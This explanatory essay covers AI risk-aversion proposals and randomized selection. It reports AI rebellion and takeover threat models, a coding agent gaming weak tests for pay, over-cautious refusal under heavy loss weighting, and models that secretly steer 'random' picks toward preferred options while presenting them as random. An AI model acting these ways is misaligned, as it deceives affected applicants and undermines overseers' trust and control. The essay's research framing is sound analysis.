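Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe, and that people who promise to pay it will do so with a probability of 51%. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.5. If a failed rebellion and a broken promise both leave it with nothing, the AI cooperates for any payment x that satisfies

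x > (1/α) · ln[p / (p − s)],

where p is the chance of payment and s is the chance that a rebellion succeeds. The answer is about $393, which Forethought converts into a wage of roughly ten cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally and had the same beliefs would want 98% of the universe.

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
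| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
| 90% | 95% | no amount is enough |

The AI must not be too averse to risk either. With a risk aversion of α = 0.1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of being paid $394, but it prefers the chance of payment when α = 0.01.

An AI whose utility levels off is still a maximizer, so the Bayesian objection to randomizing doesn't apply to it. When asked about quantilizers, Forethought replied that its own proposal is compatible with maximizing expected utility, and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The training problem is real for long tasks, but a developer can draw at random from the top tenth of a batch of single answers without any training. The two designs also protect against different failures. For example, diminishing utility in money doesn't stop a coding agent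 from writing tests that check little if they earn it the same pay as good ones.

As the last row of the table shows, the proposal shares a weakness with satisficing. If the extreme action is nearly certain to work, the AI takes it. Forethought accepts this, but expects that earlier, weaker AIs will be less sure of winning, and that people could pay them to reveal their real goals and help make later AIs safe. One reader objected that AIs would then rebel only when it was too late to stop them, so people would lose the warning a failed rebellion provides. Forethought answered that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment gives the same warning without the damage.

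Strong risk aversion can also make an AI give too much weight to losses. Under the same formula, a loss of $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million. An AI that weighed human welfare this way might refuse an instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster, even if following it would almost certainly do great good. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

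### Does caution about small bets carry over to large ones?

The most serious doubt about the proposal is whether training on small bets would still work when the stakes are high. Developers can train an AI on bets of a few dollars but cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Forethought replies that even a loose preference for likely, modest payments would help, and that researchers can test how far the training carries over. But in an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of its authors was unsure whether the approach would work reliably on superintelligent systems.

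In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) ran such a test by training a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and then offering it gambles with astronomically large prizes. With the best methods, it chose the safe option about 70% of the time, up from 2%. They conclude this is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. An AI with a 70% chance of cooperating at each of ten independent opportunities to rebel would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating at all ten.

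In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models using descriptions of a risk-averse character instead of gambles with stated odds. They gave one copy of a model a description that included the utility formula, then trained a second copy to respond to open-ended situations as the first would. They tested twelve descriptions on each of four models. Statements about what the model is, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation.

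The two Gemma models learned to behave almost exactly like the copies that were given the description, while the two Qwen models improved much less on average. But when the researchers changed the question format, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. The 90% and 95% scores each come from the best of twelve versions, so a developer who had to pick one beforehand should expect a lower score. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better.

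The training also had side effects. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable bets when the odds were close. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward, but their general knowledge hardly changed. Ordinary safety training may already make models more cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more averse to risk, including risks worth taking.

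## AI systems that select people partly at random

While quantilizers choose randomly among an AI's own possible actions, employers, lenders and universities use AI to choose among people. They usually rank applicants with a scoring model and accept from the top until they run out of places. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that when there are too few places for everyone who deserves one, chance should often decide who gets some of them.

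### Claims and cut-offs

Their argument starts from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. Two patients who need the same kidney and are alike in every relevant way have equal claims to it. Giving it to one outright ignores the other's claim, while a coin toss gives both a chance. Suppose instead that one patient has a 51% chance of survival and the other 49%. Broome finds it implausible that such a small difference should leave the second patient with no chance of getting the kidney, so he would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

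The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery would sometimes choose someone with a very weak claim over someone with a very strong one. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery. People with the strongest claims get a place, those with the weakest get none, and a weighted draw decides among those near the cut-off. A programme with room for a quarter of its applicants could give half its places to the top 12.5% and fill the rest by a weighted draw from the next 25%.

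One test of partly random selection used Swiss records from 2003 to examine which unemployed people should get help such as job training. The aim was to reach those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Of everyone in the records, 44% were out of work that long, compared with 63.3% of the quarter that the models ranked highest. Filling half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered the 63.3% by only about 0.8 percentage points.

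Another version uses a draw for the people whose rankings are least certain. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different random halves of the data. Anyone ranked in the top quarter by all 11 got a place, and anyone ranked there by only some of them entered a draw, with better odds the more models ranked them there. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into a draw among 15% of the people and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large draw around the cut-off. But retraining reveals only errors that vary with the sample. If the records undervalue a whole group, all 11 models may rank its members too low.

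The draws seem to reduce accuracy slightly. Jain and colleagues suggest that this loss may be illusory because the scores are so uncertain, but in their Swiss test, taking the top-ranked people did slightly better than the draws with all three types of model.

They would not randomize everything. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, not which defendants have the best claim to an acquittal. Lending can be similar, since a bank with enough money for every reliable borrower does not need to ration loans. But lending to a few randomly chosen people just below the cut-off could help the bank judge people correctly. The bank learns whether someone repays only by lending to them, so it would otherwise get no evidence that its rule wrongly rejects some kind of borrower.

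### One scoring rule, ten employers

Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary rejection does not necessarily wrong anyone. Human recruiters have various odd criteria, and a person rejected by one can try the next. But Creel and Hellman note that one automated system can replace thousands of human deciders. It may then shut the same person out everywhere, a problem that no single employer can see.

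Suppose 100 people apply to the same ten employers, each of which can interview ten. If all ten employers use the same ranking, the same ten people get every interview. Now suppose each employer interviews the top five and draws the other five at random from the 20 people ranked 6th to 25th. Each of those 20 has a 25% chance of an interview with any one employer and a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of at least one interview.

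| | Everyone takes the top ten | Ten separate draws | One draw that all ten share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with at least one interview | 10 | about 24 | 10 |
| Chance of an interview if ranked 8th | 100% | 94% | 25% |
| Chance of an interview if ranked 18th | 0% | 94% | 25% |
| Chance of an interview if ranked 60th | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If 62% of the applicants ranked 6th to 10th and 58% of those ranked 11th to 25th would suit the job, each employer meets on average 0.15 fewer suitable candidates in its ten interviews. In return, a strong applicant wrongly ranked 18th will almost certainly get an interview somewhere, although random selection does not help one wrongly ranked 60th.

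Many employers buy their screening from the same company. If that company makes one draw and sends the result to all of them, the lottery changes who is rejected everywhere, but not how many people are. In simulations by Jain and colleagues, where each employer drew separately, a partial lottery that lowered expected performance by about 2% reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20% when there were more than two employers.

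Using different models may not avoid the problem. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten language models from ten developers to choose between two invented job applicants. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time. This happened in 5.6% of cases with the base models, which have learned only to predict text, and in 17.3% after the further training that turns them into assistants. Ten independent coin tosses would have produced about 1%, and ten models that always agreed would have produced about 50%.

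Some of this agreement is a good sign, because further training also made the models give more weight to qualifications. But eight of the ten became less favourable to older applicants. After training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35.

These rates don't measure how many people would never find work. All ten models compared the same two people, whereas a real applicant faces different rivals for each job. Bone and colleagues also count someone as excluded if every model picks them 40% of the time, but if ten employers each asked a model once, that person would have a 99% chance of at least one interview. Variation in the models' answers would protect them, unless employers asked several times and went with the majority.

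### When applicants adapt to the rule

The discussion so far has left out how applicants react to the selection rule. Strategic classification is the study of rules that people try to satisfy by changing the information used to judge them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives the example of a university that relies on SAT scores, which students can raise through test preparation or repeated attempts without becoming better students.

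Suppose a university has one applicant at each score from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Cramming for one extra point takes effort worth a third of a place. If the cut-off is 50, the applicants with 48 and 49 cram and get in. The university can keep them out by raising the cut-off to 52, since the applicant with 49 would then need three points, which would take as much effort as a place is worth. But the qualified applicants with 50 and 51 would then have to cram to get in, and together they would waste effort worth a whole place.

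A gradual rule avoids this. The university could admit applicants with 49 a third of the time, those with 50 two thirds of the time, and everyone with 51 or more. The better chance from an extra point is then never worth more than the effort of earning it, so nobody crams. The university makes two thirds of a mistake on average, by admitting the applicant with 49 or rejecting the one with 50. If a mistake is as bad as wasting effort worth one place, this rule is better than the higher cut-off. Braverman and Garg prove that, under fairly general assumptions about the effort needed to change a score, the most efficient rule can always take this form, giving nobody a reason to change their score.

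The university has to commit itself to the gradual rule, because once nobody crams, cramming no longer distorts the scores and a sharp cut-off at 50 would select more accurately. Applicants who expect the university to switch to the cut-off will cram after all. Braverman and Garg prove that the university has this incentive to break its promise whenever a random rule is more accurate than every sharp one. The problem is worse with many universities, because each has little influence on how much students cram. The law may also require the same outcome for applicants with the same record.

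Adding noise to the test itself avoids the problem of commitment. Suppose half the applicants are qualified, and unqualified applicants cram only if it raises their chance of admission by more than 50 percentage points. With a precise test, they all cram and pass, so the university can do no better than guess. Now suppose the test is noisy, so that qualified applicants always pass and unqualified ones pass half the time without cramming. Cramming would raise their chance from 50% to 100%, which isn't enough to make them do it. The university admits everyone who passes and makes the right decision for 75% of all applicants. It has no reason to break this rule, because two thirds of those who pass are qualified and it cannot tell which.

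The amount of noise needed to deter cramming depends on how much effort cramming takes relative to the value of a place. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ points, an extra point raises the chance of passing by at most about 0.4/σ. If applicants cram only when each point gained raises their chance by more than 3 percentage points on average, nobody crams at σ = 20, where a point adds at most 2. At σ = 10, a point can add up to 4, so applicants near the cut-off cram. With no noise, everyone up to 33 points below the cut-off crams.

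Noise can also make selection fairer between groups. In an example by Braverman and Garg, a university chooses between applicants from two equally qualified groups, one of which finds cramming for the test easier. The most accurate single cut-off suits the larger group better, so the university judges the smaller group less accurately, whichever group finds cramming easier. With enough noise that nobody crams, it judges both groups equally well. These results assume that a single score decides and that cramming teaches nothing. If studying for the test makes people better students, discouraging it does some harm, and if nobody is gaming the test, noise only adds mistakes.

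### One lucky draw is enough

The noisy test works only if applicants cannot keep retaking it. An unqualified applicant who passes half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If every unqualified applicant takes the test five times, the university is right about only 52% of applicants, hardly better than with the precise test.

The same arithmetic that helps a wrongly rejected job applicant across ten employers also helps an unqualified one. Jain and colleagues reduce this danger by limiting the draw to people whose scores are nearly equal. Repeated attempts at a single organisation are harder to justify. In matching pennies, Ben loses a penny whenever he guesses wrong, but an applicant who can resubmit a form for free loses nothing when rejected. If an AI system has a random 1% chance of approving a bad application each time, someone who submits it 100 times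 has a 63% chance of getting it through.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied image classifiers to which developers had added random changes to the input in the hope of making them harder to fool. They compared a classifier that drew new random numbers for each attempt with a version that drew them once and reused them. The two were equally accurate on average at the first attempt. With repeated attempts, the random one became less reliable because an attacker needed it to fail only once, while the fixed one kept giving the same answer.

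They also tested whether three such defences needed fresh randomness. Without it, two were about as strong, while the third got 67% of cases right instead of 88%. Rotating among three fixed sets of random numbers eliminated the difference. They concluded that most of the protection came from other parts of the designs.

Randomness also makes a system harder to evaluate. When a randomized system passes a test, the evaluator has to work out whether it passed because it is strong or by chance. Several randomized defences looked good when first published but later proved weak. With a fixed system, evaluators can search the possible inputs systematically and repeat any failure they find.

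An organisation can keep most of the benefits of a lottery by drawing once for each person and reusing the result if that person applies again. It has to recognise the person, not just the document, or a slightly reworded application would get a new draw. The H-1B lottery needed passport numbers for the same reason.

### Language models asked to choose at random

Telling a language model to pick at random among the best job candidates does not work well, because the model's word probabilities come from its training and rarely match the ones the user asked for.

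*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by asking them to make random choices 50 times each, with their reasoning switched off. When GPT 5.1 tossed an imaginary coin, it answered heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. When asked for a whole number from −10 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same one every time. In another test, the models chose among four pictures of the same rose, one of them blurred too slightly for people to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the blurred one 44 times out of 50 in English and every time in Chinese. In the same way, a detail that no recruiter would notice might decide a supposedly random choice between two CVs.

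Other tests had similar results. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that models asked for a number between 1 and 100 give 37, 42 and 73 too often. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 statistical distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed on all 15.

Reasoning doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, the models should have chosen the less likely letter about 2,500 times in 14,400 decisions, but they chose it 52 times. In a weighted lottery run this way, a candidate with a one-in-three chance would almost never win.

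Showing the models their earlier choices led to a different error. When told to choose each letter half the time, Gemma 4 chose each one exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Anyone who knew the first nine choices in a sequence could predict the tenth, even though the totals look fair.

The models did far better when they could request a random number from an outside tool, choosing the less likely letter 2,522 times in 14,400, almost exactly as often as they should have. But when Foster had them play a version of matching pennies without telling them which probabilities to use, some models often did not use the tool. Gemma 4 requested a number in only 7% of its decisions when the prizes were unequal. An opponent who knew how the four worst models tended to play could have earned 4% to 14% more than against a perfect player.

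A model can also use the tool and still select the option it rates higher. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities, then to pick at random between pairs of them for a group of friends. They measured how closely the picks followed the ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Help available to GPT-5.5 | Correlation between its ratings and its "random" picks |
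|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| A clock that gives the time to a millionth of a second | 0.53 |
| A coin toss | 0.14 |

A model could have used the clock to choose fairly by fixing a rule before reading it, such as taking the first option if the last digit was even. But GPT-5.5 often read the clock first and then chose the rule. Claude Opus 4.7 did this too. It preferred a mountain hike to a nightclub, and in two runs it used different rules that both led to the hike. With a coin, it is harder to choose the rule afterward because heads usually means the first option. The models mostly presented their picks as random.

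Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings may partly reflect the models' estimates of what would be good for the friends, and nobody's job was at stake. Still, if an employer used a model that favours younger applicants to make the draw, its bias could decide a result presented as random.

The draw should therefore happen outside the model. The model can score the applicants, but ordinary software should form the pool, apply a rule fixed in advance and use a random number the model cannot influence, such as one from a public source. Giving the model a random-number tool is not enough if it can decide whether to use the tool or what the number means. Quantilizers and soft best-of-N avoid this problem if a program outside the model makes the final selection.

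### Explaining a decision that chance made

People rejected by an automated system often have a right to know why. European data-protection law entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. If a random draw decided between two applicants with the same score, nothing about the rejected applicant explains why the other was chosen.

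An organisation can still explain the procedure. In the hiring example, an employer could tell an unsuccessful applicant that she ranked 18th of 100, that it interviewed the top five, and that the next 20 each had a one-in-four chance. It could also tell her which random number it used and how that number determined the winners. She would then know that she was good enough to be considered and need not look for a fault to correct. An employer that hid the draw would have to invent a reason, and she might waste effort acting on it.

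The draw determines only part of the decision. The applicant ranked 60th never entered it, so the employer owes him an ordinary explanation of his score. The applicant ranked 18th did enter, but she may still ask why she was not in the top five and, if the lottery was weighted, why her chance was lower than someone else's. Without these explanations, an employer could give older applicants worse odds and blame their rejections on bad luck.

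Organisations often resist publishing such details because applicants could use them to game the system. This is a good objection to publishing a sharp cut-off, but a weaker one to publishing the gradual rule, which Braverman and Garg designed on the assumption that applicants know it. They also doubt that organisations can keep a rule secret, since information about it tends to leak.

The explanation should come from the records of the draw, not from a language model's account of its choice. In the tests by Betley and colleagues, a user who believed the models' accounts would usually have thought the choice was random.
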